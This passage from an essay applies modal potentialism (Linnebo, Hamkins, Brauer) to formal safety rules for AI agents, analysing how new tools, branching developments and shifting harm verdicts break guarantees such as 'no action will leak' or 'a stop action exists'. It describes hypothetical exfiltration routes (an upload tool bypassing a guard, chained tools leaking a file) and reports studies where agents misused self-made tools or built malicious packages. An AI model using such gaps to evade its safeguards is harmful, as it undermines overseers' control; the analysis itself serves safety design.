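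Whether sets of numbers are definite depends on which means of generation a philosopher accepts. Roughly, predicativists such as Weyl accept a set only if we can define it without relying on a totality to which it already belongs. They hold that the numbers are definite but the sets of numbers are not. Linnebo also develops a strict potentialist version of Cantor's theory, in which the subsets of any given set are definite but the sets as a whole are not. Reverse Subsumption leads to a contradiction in that theory, because it would make the sets as a whole definite and so let them form a set.

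A kind can be definite even if its instances never form a completed collection. Weyl thought that the natural numbers were clearly demarcated even though they could never all be available together. This gives another reply to Cantor's domain principle, because a definite kind can support claims about all numbers without a finished collection. Similarly, a designer can reason about all the strings in A* without accepting Cantor's view of the infinite.

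### A new basic action

The following example applies the definitions to agents, which Linnebo does not discuss. The guarded agent's sending action s does nothing after an r in the same action. Suppose it is settled that the guard stays in place and that existing actions keep their effects.

"String over r, w and s" is then a definite kind. Chaining can produce every finite string of these letters, so no later invention can add a new one. Each string is safe, so it is settled that all of them are, and a rule that is true under chaining will stay true whatever is invented later.

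"Action" is not a definite kind. Suppose an administrator gives the agent an account with an online storage service, and with it a new basic action u, which uploads a file directly from the disk. No chain of r, w and s does this. The action u contains neither an r nor an s, so the guard never responds, and a single u puts the private file on someone else's server. Even p leaked only after an r. At stage 0, before anyone has created the account, the two versions of the rule therefore have different truth values:

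- □ᴳ∀a Safe(a) is true. Every action that the agent can build from what it has now is safe.
- □ᴰ∀a Safe(a) is false. It is not settled that every action will be safe, whatever means may arise.

This is a counterexample to Reverse Subsumption for actions, and it shows that "every future action" has a weaker and a stronger reading. A designer who promises that no future action will leak must say which reading they mean. The weaker promise may be enough for a sealed device whose owner cannot add anything, but for an office assistant it would not cover the accounts that a customer connects next month.

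Requirements about stopping also have two strengths, but the order is reversed. "Present means could produce a stop action", ◇ᴳ∃a Stops(a), is stronger than "a stop action might arise somehow", ◇ᴰ∃a Stops(a). If the agent's own operations are the only means that count, the backup agent that could not stop while copying files satisfied just the weaker requirement.

That condition matters because we still have to decide whose means are "present". The developers could perhaps write u now with the software on their own computers. If their operations count, u is already reachable and even □ᴳ∀a Safe(a) is false.

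"Action" is often indefinite because it isn't settled which tools an agent can ever have. Linnebo lists several principles about definite kinds that follow from little more than logic and the definitions. One is that if a kind is definite, and each of its members has a definite kind of thing associated with it, then all these associated things together form a definite kind. A call to a tool is usually a finite string of characters, so the possible calls to any one tool form a definite kind. If it is settled which tools the agent can ever have, it is therefore also settled which calls it can ever make. A designer who wants a definite domain of actions should look first at how new tools become available to the agent.

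Linnebo also shows that we can leave the determination modality unwritten if we accept a different logic. With neither modality written, "all" stands for □ᴰ∀, "some" for ◇ᴳ∃ and "not" for □ᴰ¬, and the valid arguments are exactly those of intuitionistic logic. Adding Reverse Subsumption restores classical logic. Without it, the classical law "either all actions are safe or some action is not" fails for the guarded agent at stage 0. The first half fails because u may arrive, and the second because present means cannot produce an unsafe action. A designer who has shown that the agent cannot now build a leaking action therefore cannot conclude that all actions are safe. The law does hold for a definite kind, such as the strings over r, w and s, provided that each string is either safe or not.

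Linnebo can treat □ᴰ as a "black box" because mathematicians largely agree about examples such as the law that sets with the same elements are identical. The application to agents is weaker because very little about an agent is settled in such a strong sense. A designer therefore has to list the facts that count as fixed, such as a missing network card or a lock on permissions, and defend the list. We can work out from a description of the agent which stages generation reaches, but the wider range of stages depends on assumptions about the people and organizations around it.

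The two cases also differ in why Reverse Subsumption fails. For Cantor's sets, Reverse Subsumption leads to a contradiction, so nobody can make the sets as a whole definite by decree. Supposing that an agent will never gain another tool leads to no contradiction, so its owner can try to make that true. The practical question is what the owner would have to give up to do so.

### Recombination and new means in real agents

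Recent studies describe many agents that write, share or adopt tools. The studies do not use Linnebo's distinction, but we can apply it to these tools with a simple test. A new tool is a recombination if the agent's existing operations could have produced the same effects. It brings a new means if those effects depend on something the agent lacked, such as a password, a device or an account with an outside service.

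By this test, most tools that agents write for themselves are recombinations. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, describe an agent that acts only by typing commands into a terminal. They define its terminal action space as fixed, but the programs it can run at time t include those it has written and saved so far:

Pₜ = P(supplied) ∪ P(written by the agent up to t)

The set of programs grows, but each program the agent writes consists of instructions that the agent could have issued without saving them. The terminal commands correspond to r, w and s, and the saved programs to chains.

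Saving work can still make a large practical difference. On a test of long desktop tasks, Lu and colleagues found that one model earned 67.9% of the available credit with the file system and 55.5% without it. The agent also keeps notes and intermediate results in its files, so this comparison does not isolate the value of the tools.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It tested the same two models with five different sets of means on 174 tasks in a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany) and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents). In one setup, the agent could only call tools from a fixed catalog. In another, it could act only by writing programs that combined those tools. The other three gave it a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, either alone, with the catalog, or with a permanent folder for tools the agent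 had made. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Means of acting | TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catalog | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs over the catalog | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and catalog | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell and self-made tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

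Letting the agents combine catalog tools in programs raised the score by 8 points in one case and lowered it slightly in the other three. Replacing the catalog with a shell raised the score by between 4.8 and 24.5 points. Letting the agents add their own tools to the shell brought no detectable overall gain, although they made 75 tools and reused 42 of them in later tasks.

This fits the idea that new means matter more than recombination, but it does not test that idea cleanly. A shell also makes it easier to combine operations, which may explain some of its advantage. The scores also measure useful work, not danger. For example, the chain rs leaks the file but would add nothing to an agent's score on office tasks.

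Mak and colleagues recommend the shell when an organization can isolate the code the agent runs, and programs over the catalog when security or legal rules require a fixed list of tools. Using such programs comes close to making "action" a definite kind. Each one is a finite text that calls approved tools, so a rule about all of them has a fixed scope as long as the catalog does not change. In these tests, the programs scored between 6.8 and 22 points lower than the shell.

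Even a fixed catalog does not settle everything that could happen. The agents in the simulated company could message coworkers, so an agent with no upload tool could ask a coworker to upload the file. That coworker might have accounts that nobody listed. What people may do in response to messages does not form a definite kind, even though the messages themselves do.

Recombining existing means can also give a model an ability it lacked in practice. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports that tools written by language models mainly help models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them, and that stronger models gain little or even do worse. A weak model with a shell could in principle have typed the same program, but it might never have come up with it. A designer predicting what an agent is likely to do therefore needs to consider shared tools, even when they add no new means.

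Automatic tests of novelty may not detect the difference. The system in *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) writes a tool for a scientific problem when it cannot find a suitable one, checks that the tool works and breaks it into small reusable functions. It adds a function to its library only if the function is different enough from those already there. This helps avoid duplicates, but similarity is a poor guide to whether something is a new means of making actions. A tool that uploads a file may look almost the same as one that saves it to the disk, while a long chain of familiar steps may look unlike anything in the library.

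### Tools from outside

New means usually come from other people and organizations. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Only about 4,888 of them existed in January 2025, 13 months before the count ended. These tools are supplied by programs called MCP servers, and the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same 13 months. Connecting an agent to a payment service gives it a new means in the strict sense, because no amount of programming will move money from an account the agent cannot reach.

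Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. These figures don't show how many servers brought new means of acting, since an AI or a person could write either a connection to a bank or a tool that only rearranges text. They also don't show how many agents use these tools, since Stein estimated the tools' popularity from downloads rather than by observing calls.

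Public collections of tools raise a difficulty for the generation modality. Linnebo limits it to operations whose result depends only on the operation and its input. "Install the package with exactly this code" qualifies, but "install whatever the collection offers under this name" does not, because the owner may later replace the package. If an agent has permission to install packages by name, its present means do not settle what it will get.

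Agents allowed to add tools do not always add them. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents started with more than 120 tools and could write new ones, but a new tool needed 70% of the votes at the town hall and a code review before everyone could use it. Across the five towns, the agents added only two tools, using one six times and the other three times. Akkil and colleagues judged that neither materially extended what the agents could do.

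The small number is weak evidence about agents in general, because the towns ran on cheaper models, all the agents in two of them died before the end, and the vote and review may have discouraged proposals. The agents did pursue other projects, though. Those in one town added 32 articles to their constitution but only one tool to their catalog.

### Harm without new means

Recombining existing means can do damage even when no new means are added. *Safety is Non-Compositional* made this point in general terms, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* provides measurements for tools that agents make themselves. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks and gave them to agents built on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to make a tool, such as one that unpacks a file archive. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as an archive built to overwrite a system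 file.

On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5% of the tasks the tool itself was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Inspecting each tool when the agent makes it would therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and another language model judged the results, so the exact rates may not carry over to current agents. The results still show that a list of approved tools can be correct while the agent's use of them is unsafe.

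The same researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular public software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. When instructed to check whether a project was safe, it refused 69% of the time.

Such a package may not give the agent a new means, even though it comes from outside. If the agent already has a shell, an internet connection and access to the private file, the malicious code may do only what the agent could have done itself. Uploading the file is then a short program that the agent could write at stage 0, not a new basic action, so without a barrier even the weaker rule, □ᴳ∀a Safe(a), is false from the start.

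## Whether developments converge and verdicts on actions stay fixed

The mirroring theorem lets a designer reason about □∀ and ◇∃ by the ordinary rules for "all" and "some", but only if developments converge and atomic statements are stable. Both conditions hold for sets but fail for many agents.

Linnebo defends convergence by pointing out that generating an object never "uses up" the operation or the material. Agents, however, spend money, fill disks and lose permissions, and any of these can make a tool permanently unavailable.

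### A key that works once

Suppose an agent holds a licence key that works once and unlocks either a backup tool or an audit tool. From the key stage, where the key is unused, the agent can reach the backup stage or the audit stage, where it has the corresponding tool, but it cannot get from either of these to the other. The key is not an action, so using it removes nothing from the domain, and a backup tool remains a backup tool. The example meets every condition of the theorem except convergence.

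| Formula | Key stage | Backup stage | Audit stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇∃x Backup(x) | true | true | false |
| ◇∃x Audit(x) | true | false | true |
| ◇∃x ◇∃y (Backup(x) ∧ Audit(y)) | false | false | false |
| ◇□∃x Backup(x) | true | true | false |
| □◇∃x Backup(x) | false | true | false |

At the key stage, the first two formulas are true and the third is false, so once translated, "there is a backup tool" and "there is an audit tool" no longer imply "there are both." A designer whose checklist requires both tools could correctly mark each item as achievable, even though the agent can never satisfy the whole list.

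The last two rows of the table refute the convergence axiom, ◇□p → □◇p. Let p be "a backup tool exists". The agent can make p permanently true by using the key on the backup tool, so ◇□p is true at the key stage. But p is impossible from the audit stage on, so □◇p is false.

### When developments meet again

Some splits caused by spending are temporary. An agent with €100 can buy only one of two €60 tools, but if its owner tops up the budget every month, it can buy the other later, and the two developments meet. An administrator might also issue a second key. Whether an agent's developments converge therefore depends on which stages count as accessible. The key example diverges if we count only what the agent can do with its own means, but may converge if we include what other people could supply.

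This reverses Linnebo's picture, in which generation from present means converges but the wider modality of determination need not. It also breaks his principle that certain abilities are never lost, ◇ᴳ□ᴰφ → □ᴰ◇ᴳφ. At the key stage, the agent could permanently settle that it has a backup tool, but it might later lose the ability to get one.

Administrators cannot reverse some losses. For example, if an agent overwrites the only copy of a data set, no administrator can later provide a tool that needs that data.

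Other conflicts arise only from how things are named. In *Varieties of Potentialism*, Hamkins (2023) distinguishes systems where a later stage contains the earlier one exactly as it was from those where it may contain a copy whose objects have different names. Many natural systems fail to converge if the earlier stage must be kept exactly, but in algebra two developments can often be combined once copies are allowed. If two copies of an agent each save a different program as "tool 17", no later stage has both under that number. Renumbering one of the programs solves this problem, but renaming would not allow the key to be used a second time.

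### Lines, meeting paths and branches

According to *Varieties of Class-Theoretic Potentialism* (2021), a key question for any potentialist system is which modal axioms hold in addition to those of S4. Hamkins and Linnebo classify systems by which of these axioms hold. The agents in the last column are new illustrations.

| Logic | Axiom added to S4 | How the stages are arranged | Agent of this kind |
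|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | none | developments may split for good | one that keeps making irreversible choices |
| S4.2 | ◇□p → □◇p | any two developments can meet | one that can install two free tools in either order |
| S4.3 | (◇p ∧ ◇q) → ◇[(p ∧ ◇q) ∨ (q ∧ ◇p)] | a single line | one that receives numbered updates in a set order |
| S5 | ◇□p → p | whatever could become permanent is already true | one with fixed tools and a setting that anyone can change back |

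The axiom of S4.3 means that if p and q are both possible, the agent can reach one of them without ruling out the other. This fails for the agent with two free tools. Let p be "it has the backup tool but not the audit tool", and let q be the reverse. Both are possible at the start, but installing either tool makes one true and the other permanently false. The two developments still meet at the stage where the agent has both tools, so the axiom of S4.2 holds.

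It is usually easy to show that a system obeys a given logic, because the arrangement of the stages guarantees the axioms. Showing that it obeys no further principles is harder. Hamkins and Linnebo do this with statements whose truth values one can control by moving from stage to stage:

- A **switch** is a statement that can become true and can become false from every stage. "Debug mode is on" is a switch if anyone can always change the setting.
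- A **dial** is a list of statements of which exactly one is true at each stage, where any of them can become the true one. The choice of English, French or German as the agent's language is a dial with three positions.
- A **button** is a statement that can become permanently true from every stage. For the agent that chains r, w and s, "the action rs exists" is a button. The agent pushes it by making rs, and nothing can undo that.
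- A **ratchet** is a series of buttons in which each implies the ones before it, and which can advance one step at a time. "Some action has more than 1 letter", "more than 2 letters", "more than 4 letters" and so on form a ratchet for the same agent.

Switches are independent if every combination of settings remains reachable, and buttons are independent if pushing one need not push another. If a system has arbitrarily many independent switches, its valid principles are all contained in S5. If it also has arbitrarily many independent buttons, its valid principles are all contained in S4.2. If it has long ratchets alongside the switches instead of buttons, its valid principles are all contained in S4.3.

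For S4.2, the reason is that any principle outside the logic fails in some finite arrangement of stages of a particular shape, and buttons and switches can simulate every such arrangement. Two buttons, for instance, give four patterns: neither pushed, only the first pushed, only the second pushed, and both pushed. The two free tools are buttons in this sense, and the principle that failed for them was the axiom of S4.3.

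"The agent has a backup tool" is not a button in the example of the key, because the agent cannot make it true from the audit stage. Using the key on one tool disables the button for the other. According to Hamkins and Linnebo, the potentialist translation works as it should for S4.2 and stronger logics but fails below S4.2. A single key is enough to make it fail. But one key does not by itself make the logic exactly S4, because one choice between two tools never gives three mutually exclusive permanent outcomes, and S4 allows any number.

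### Branching when nothing is used up

Hamkins gives an example from arithmetic in which developments split although nothing is used up or lost. The stages are models of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. Some of these models, called "nonstandard", also contain numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. One stage leads to another when the later model keeps all the earlier numbers, with their sums and products, and adds new ones only above them.

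The example uses the universal algorithm, a program discovered by W. Hugh Woodin. The program prints a list of numbers, and Peano arithmetic proves that the list is finite. Given any model and any longer list in it that begins with the numbers printed so far, the model has an extension in which the program prints exactly that longer list.

Hamkins gives a simple version of the program, which works in rounds. In each round, it searches for a proof that it will not print a certain list in that round and then stop for good. If it finds one, it prints that list. Each proof must use a smaller part of the axioms than the one before, so only finitely many rounds can succeed. In the ordinary natural numbers, no round succeeds. If any did, there would be a last one, and in that round the program would have done exactly what the proof ruled out, so true axioms would have proved something false.

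If a round is unsuccessful in a nonstandard model, that model contains no proof, from a suitable part of the axioms, that the program will not print the desired list and then stop. Within the model, those axioms are therefore consistent with the statement that the program does so, and we can use the combined theory to construct a larger model in which the statement is true.

The list might begin with 17 in one extension and with 18 in another. Once a number is in first place it stays there, so the two have no common extension. Hamkins proves that when statements may mention particular numbers in the model, the valid modal principles are exactly those of S4.

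This shows that growth without loss is not enough for convergence. It does not show how to build an agent that branches, because a computer running the program would never print anything if the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. Linnebo's argument also assumes that the operation and its input determine the result, and an agent can violate this assumption without using up any resources. For example, an agent may be free to write anything as the first line of a permanent, append-only record, but once it has written that line, no other line can ever be the first.

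### What is inevitable

*Divergent Potentialism* (Brauer, Linnebo and Shapiro 2022) studies possibilities that can be realized individually but not together. Its main example is the free choice sequence, introduced by L. E. J. Brouwer, in which someone picks numbers one after another without end and each choice is final. The fifth number could be 0 or 1, but no development of the sequence contains both outcomes.

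The operator ◇ is too weak to describe such a process, because it expresses only that there could be a fifth number, and there will be one whatever the person chooses. In *The Modal Logic of Potential Infinity*, Brauer (2020) therefore argues that a potentialist who accepts branching needs a further operator for what eventually happens in every possible expansion. Brauer (2023), in *A Classical Modal Theory of Lawless Sequences*, writes this operator as I, for "inevitably", and defines it using paths. A path from a stage is a chain of accessible stages, each leading to the next, to which we can add no further stage. Iφ is true at a stage if every path from it contains a stage at which φ is true.

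At the key stage, neither "a backup tool exists" nor "an audit tool exists" is inevitable, but "a backup tool or an audit tool exists" is, because each path ends with one of the tools. To allow for the agent never using the key, we have to add an endless path on which it keeps developing in other ways. The disjunction is then no longer inevitable. Anyone who uses the operator must therefore decide which kinds of delay are possible.

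Two principles that fail for ◇ hold for I. If an F is inevitable and a G is inevitable, then it is inevitable that both exist, provided that objects never disappear and that F and G are stable. Every path contains a stage with an F and a stage with a G, and the later of the two has both. Moreover, one of Brauer's axioms resembles the convergence axiom, with I in place of ◇:

I□p → □Ip

Suppose I□p is true at a stage S, and let T be any stage accessible from S. We can extend any path from T backwards so that it starts at S. The extended path contains a stage at which p becomes permanent. If that stage comes before T, then p is true at T. Otherwise, the stage lies on the original path from T. In both cases the original path reaches p, so Ip is true at T, whether or not developments converge.

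Brauer and colleagues use the operator in a new translation, which replaces ∃ with I∃ and keeps □∀ for ∀. It also changes the other connectives, so that "φ or ψ" becomes roughly "inevitably, φ or ψ". The translated sentences obey intuitionistic rather than classical logic. Brauer had proved in 2020 that adding I to S4 makes the set of valid formulas so complex that no computer program could list them all, so no complete set of axioms is possible. He concluded that there is unlikely to be any natural translation of ordinary mathematics into the potentialist's language when developments branch. An intuitionistic translation is compatible with that result, but it offers less than the mirroring theorem does when developments converge.

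For an agent, the operator gives a third version of the requirement that every state have a way to stop:

□∀s I∃a Stops(a, s)

Requiring that a stop action inevitably come to exist is stronger than requiring that one could, because developers who are free never to install it meet only the weaker requirement. But "inevitably" sets no deadline, so even the stronger requirement is too weak for an emergency stop.

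### Which rules survive branching

A prohibition of the form □∀a Safe(a) keeps its meaning when developments split, because its definition doesn't require the branches to meet. It still implies that each existing action will stay safe, by the converse Barcan formula, which requires only that domains never shrink. Once the prohibition is true, it stays true, because every stage accessible from a later stage is already accessible now.

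A false prohibition, however, can become true. Suppose the backup tool leaks private data whenever it runs and the audit tool is harmless. Then □∀a Safe(a) is false at the key stage and true at the audit stage. This could not happen if developments converged and "safe" were stable, because a leaking action that was once possible would remain possible. The owner of a branching agent can permanently remove a danger by spending the key on the harmless tool.

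Branching can also prevent harmful combinations of tools. Suppose instead that the audit tool reads a private file into working memory, the backup tool sends whatever is in working memory to an outside server, and the agent can chain its actions. Each tool is harmless alone, but chaining them would leak the file, as with Spera's unsafe unions of safe sets. Since the agent can never have both tools, □∀a Safe(a) is true at the key stage.

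The fixed-domain reading gives the wrong result here if the designer takes the domain to be all chains of the two tools, because some of these chains leak. The designer can instead include only the chains that occur on one branch or the other, which are all safe. But this domain still contains both tools, so "there are a backup tool and an audit tool" is true of it. No single domain represents what the agent can have at one time, because the branches have no common limit. Hamkins's charge that convergent potentialism is actualism in disguise therefore does not apply to this agent, as he regards radical branching as the more truly potentialist view.

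Requirements that something be possible are much less reliable under branching. Suppose the key unlocks either a way to stop the agent while it copies files or a way to stop it while it deletes them, but not both. At the key stage, ∀s ◇∃a Stops(a, s) is true because each state could get a stop action. But ◇∀s ∃a Stops(a, s) is false because the two states can never both have one. The full translation, □∀s ◇∃a Stops(a, s), is also false, because once one state has a stop action, the other can no longer get one. Leaving out the initial box would hide this conflict.

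### Verdicts that change

The theorem's other condition is stability. Linnebo takes atomic statements to be stable because generating new objects does not change the "intrinsic" properties of old ones. Containing an r before an s is an intrinsic property of a string. But whether an action is harmful usually depends on things outside the action, so the same action can be harmful at one stage and harmless at another.

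Sometimes the verdict on an action changes because the circumstances change. Emailing a company's quarterly results to a journalist is harmful before they are published and harmless afterwards. Restarting a server may be harmful during working hours and harmless at night, and this cycle repeats every day. "Restarting the server would be harmful" is then a switch in Hamkins and Linnebo's sense. Its truth value never settles, so no limit structure can contain a final verdict on it.

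A new action can also change the verdict on an old one. Posting a table of anonymous medical records may be harmless until someone builds a tool that matches the records with names. At the start, the posting is harmless and the tool could be built, but the posting is not harmless at any stage where the tool exists. The translated inference therefore fails, as it did with the key. This can happen on a single line of development, so convergence does not prevent the failure.

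A third cause is a change in the concept of harm. A company may decide that "private data" includes employees' locations, or its engineers may retrain the model that an agent uses to judge its actions. The action and its effects stay the same, but the action now counts as harmful.

The prohibition □∀a Safe(a) still makes sense in all these cases, but it may be stricter than its author intends. It is false before the company publishes its results, just because an action exists that would be harmful today. The company wants something closer to □∀a (Available(a) → Safe(a)), with a gate that blocks the email until publication. This works only if "available" changes whenever "safe" does.

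### Where withdrawn actions go

If withdrawn actions stay in the domain, the predicate "available" is unstable, because operators grant and withdraw permissions. Removing those actions makes the predicate unnecessary but allows domains to shrink.

The converse Barcan formula, which infers ∀a □Safe(a) from □∀a Safe(a), fails when domains shrink. Suppose an agent schedules a weekly export of its files, an operator then removes the export tool, and someone later adds a private file to the folder. If removing the tool takes the export out of the domain, □∀a Safe(a) can be true, because every action that exists at each stage is safe there. But ∀a □Safe(a) is false at the start, because the export exists then and will become unsafe when the private file is added. The scheduled job may still run and publish that file, and the rule □∀a Safe(a) no longer covers the export.

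It therefore seems better to keep withdrawn actions in the domain and accept that "available" is unstable. The loss is limited, because the mirroring theorem requires stability only for the atomic statements in the language we apply it to. If developments converge, we can still drop the modal operators when reasoning about stable features, such as which letters a chain contains; we have to keep them when reasoning about permissions.

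### Tying the verdict to a stage

One way to make "safe" stable is to add the stage to the predicate. Let Safe(a, t) mean that a is safe at stage t. The server restart can be safe at one stage and unsafe at the next, but each of these facts remains true forever. The prohibition then becomes

□∀t □∀a (Exists(a, t) → Safe(a, t))

Stages are now among the things we quantify over, and this can prevent developments from converging. The agent that can install two free tools in either order is again an example. It ends up with the same two tools either way, but one history contains a stage with only the backup tool, and the other contains a stage with only the audit tool. If past stages are objects in the domain, no later stage contains both of these, so the developments never converge. We could fix this by putting all possible stages in the domain from the start, but they would then form a fixed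 totality, which a potentialist hoped to avoid.

Tying the verdict to circumstances avoids the problem with histories. Safe(a, c) means that action a would be safe in circumstances c, whether or not they ever arise. The verdict is stable as long as the concept of harm stays fixed, but someone has to describe everything relevant in c. For an agent that works on the internet, that could include other people's tools, such as one that matches anonymous records with names.

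Another repair is to fix the verdict at the first stage, so that "safe" always means "safe given the initial circumstances and standards". This too is stable, but the verdicts go out of date. The quarterly results stay forbidden after publication, and posting the medical records stays permitted after the matching tool appears. The original standards may also fail to cover kinds of action that nobody had considered.

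A designer could fix only the standards and let the circumstances vary. The predicate would remain unstable, so the mirroring theorem would still not apply, but the agent could not make its rule easier to satisfy by changing its own concept of harm. Any mistakes in the first standards would become permanent, unless people outside the agent could correct them.

Another option is to give up classical logic instead of trying to make "safe" stable. Gödel's translation puts a box in front of every atomic statement, so "safe" becomes "safe from now on". It also translates "not" as □¬ and leaves ∃ without a diamond. Linnebo recalls a theorem that an argument is valid in intuitionistic logic if and only if its Gödel translation is valid in S4. The theorem requires neither convergence nor stable atomic statements, so it covers agents whose developments branch and verdicts that change, as long as domains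 never shrink.

"All actions are safe" translates as □∀a □Safe(a), which is equivalent to the familiar □∀a Safe(a). "In every state there is a way to stop" becomes □∀s ∃a □Stops(a, s). This has the plain ∃ that an operator needs, but it also requires the action to keep working. The translation therefore suits both prohibitions and guaranteed options, while the potentialist translation could not handle both.

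Some classical inferences are no longer valid. For example, "Either all actions are safe or not all of them are" fails at the key stage if the backup tool leaks and the audit tool is harmless. The first half is false because not all accessible actions are safe. The second half now means that "all actions are safe" can never become true. This is also false, because it would become true if the agent used the key on the audit tool.

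## Whether an agent can seek the best of all actions

A prohibition such as □∀a Safe(a) can cover actions that do not exist yet, because it only requires the agent to avoid certain actions. An objective requires the agent to choose an action, and the agent can choose only from the actions it has. If better actions keep becoming available at later stages, there may be no best action to choose.

### Best at each stage and best for good

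Let U(a) be the utility of action a, a number that measures how well a serves the objective. In ordinary logic, "there is a best action" is ∃a∀b U(a) ≥ U(b). With modal operators, it can mean two different things:

- □∃a∀b U(a) ≥ U(b): every accessible stage has an action at least as good as all the others at that stage.
- ◇∃a□∀b U(a) ≥ U(b): there could come to be an action that nothing generated later will better.

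The second formula is the potentialist translation. For the agent that chains r, w and s, the first formula can be true while the second is false. Suppose a string of n letters has utility 1 − 1/n. At stage 0, every action has one letter and a utility of 0. The longest strings have 2 letters at stage 1, 4 at stage 2 and 8 at stage 3, so the best utility rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. As with the greatest number, each finite stage has a best action, but chaining it with itself gives a better one, so no action stays best. A designer who tested the agent at every stage would find a best action each time, and could wrongly conclude that "the best of all actions" refers to something.

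Both formulas assume that an action's utility stays the same as the agent develops, but values in an MDP can change because they depend on what the agent can do later. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 must commit to one of two jobs. The first gives a reward of 2 per step and the second gives 1, so they are worth 20 and 10. Suppose also that the agent will later gain a tool that works only in the second job and gives a reward of 3 per step. The second job will then be worth 30 and the first still 20, so the second may be the better choice. The comparison U(a) ≥ U(b) is therefore unstable, and the mirroring theorem does not apply to it. A designer could restore stability by calculating values as if the agent already had every action it will ever get, but the designer would need to know what those actions are.

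### Settling for less than the best

An objective can instead ask for an action that is nearly as good as anything that could follow:

◇∃a□∀b U(a) ≥ U(b) − ε

This is true in the example for every ε above 0. Every string has a utility below 1, so for example, a string of 100 letters, with a utility of 0.99, is within 0.01 of anything that could follow. The agent can choose such a string from stage 7 on, when strings of up to 128 letters exist.

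The same holds whenever utilities have an upper limit. Let M be the smallest number that no utility at any accessible stage exceeds. For any ε > 0, some accessible action has a utility above M − ε, because otherwise M − ε would be a smaller number with the same property. No later action can exceed M, so none can improve on this one by as much as ε. The argument works even if developments do not converge, but it needs the upper limit. If the utility of a string were its length, the agent could improve on any action by any margin. Discounted rewards have an upper limit, since an agent that earns at most R per step can earn at most R/(1 − γ) in total.

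However, the agent has to know roughly where the limit lies to recognize a near-best action. A "good enough" objective avoids this by fixing a threshold c and requiring only that U(a) ≥ c. It doesn't compare a with other actions, so an action that meets the threshold still meets it when more actions become available, as long as utilities are stable. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent can stop at stage 2. But the designer has to choose the threshold well, because the agent will never reach a threshold of 1.

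A threshold can also depend on how new actions arise. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms", like the levers of slot machines, without knowing their average rewards. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) studies an agent that draws arms from an unknown distribution. Near-optimal arms may be arbitrarily rare, so the target is defined by a quantile, such as the top 1% of the distribution. Whatever the distribution, 459 random draws have a 99% chance of including an arm that good, although the agent still has to test the arms to identify it. For an agent that develops, this target depends on how it currently generates actions, and an action in the top 1% now might be ordinary once the agent has a new way to generate them.

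Another option is to apply "best" only to the actions available at present. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (2026) allows an endless supply of new arms and compares the agent at each time with the best arm available at that time. This standard has the form □∃a∀b, not ◇∃a□∀b. The agent's regret is the total expected reward by which it falls short of these arms. Comparing the agent with the best arm of the final stage would overstate what it could have achieved, because that arm may not have been available earlier.

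Even this standard can be too demanding for an agent that has to learn which arms are good. *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal and Jain, 2020) proves that if the best arm is equally likely to arrive at any time, no algorithm can make the average regret per step fall towards zero. An algorithm can do so if the best arm tends to arrive early, or if a large fraction of all the arms arrives early. In the example of the strings, the best action is always among the newest, but the improvements soon become so small that an agent loses little by ignoring them.

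### Looking for actions that already exist

An agent may also fail to find the best action because it does not know that the action exists. Halpern and colleagues work out when an agent can overcome this ignorance. In their model, an "explore" action leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th exploration in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and the first t − 1 explorations found nothing.

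How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so the chance of success rises. Someone looking for a proof may become increasingly doubtful that one exists, so the chance falls. If each exploration randomly tests some space of potential actions, the chance stays the same.

The main result is that the agent can learn to play near-optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. That is, it can come as close as we like to the best average reward, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. If the sum converges and no single attempt is certain to succeed, in general no algorithm can guarantee this.

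One example shows how a search can fail even when the agent knows almost everything. There is a single state and one known action, with reward r₁. The agent knows that exactly one other action exists and that its reward, r₂, is higher. It does not know what the action is. Let D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance of failing at attempt k is then

1 − 1/(k + 1)² = k/(k + 1) × (k + 2)/(k + 1)

When we multiply these chances for the first t attempts, nearly everything cancels:

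(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × … × (t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1)) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The chance that the agent has not found the better action is 0.55 after 9 tries and 0.505 after 99, and it never falls below one half. The agent's expected reward cannot exceed (r₁ + r₂)/2, however long it searches.

Two other discovery probabilities, added here for comparison, have sums that grow without limit. The table gives the chance of still missing the action.

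| Tries | D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)² | D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) | D(1, t) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 999 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

The search in the first column starts with a 25% chance of success and the search in the last column starts with only a 1% chance, but only the first can fail forever. The initial chance of success is therefore a poor guide to whether a search will eventually find everything.

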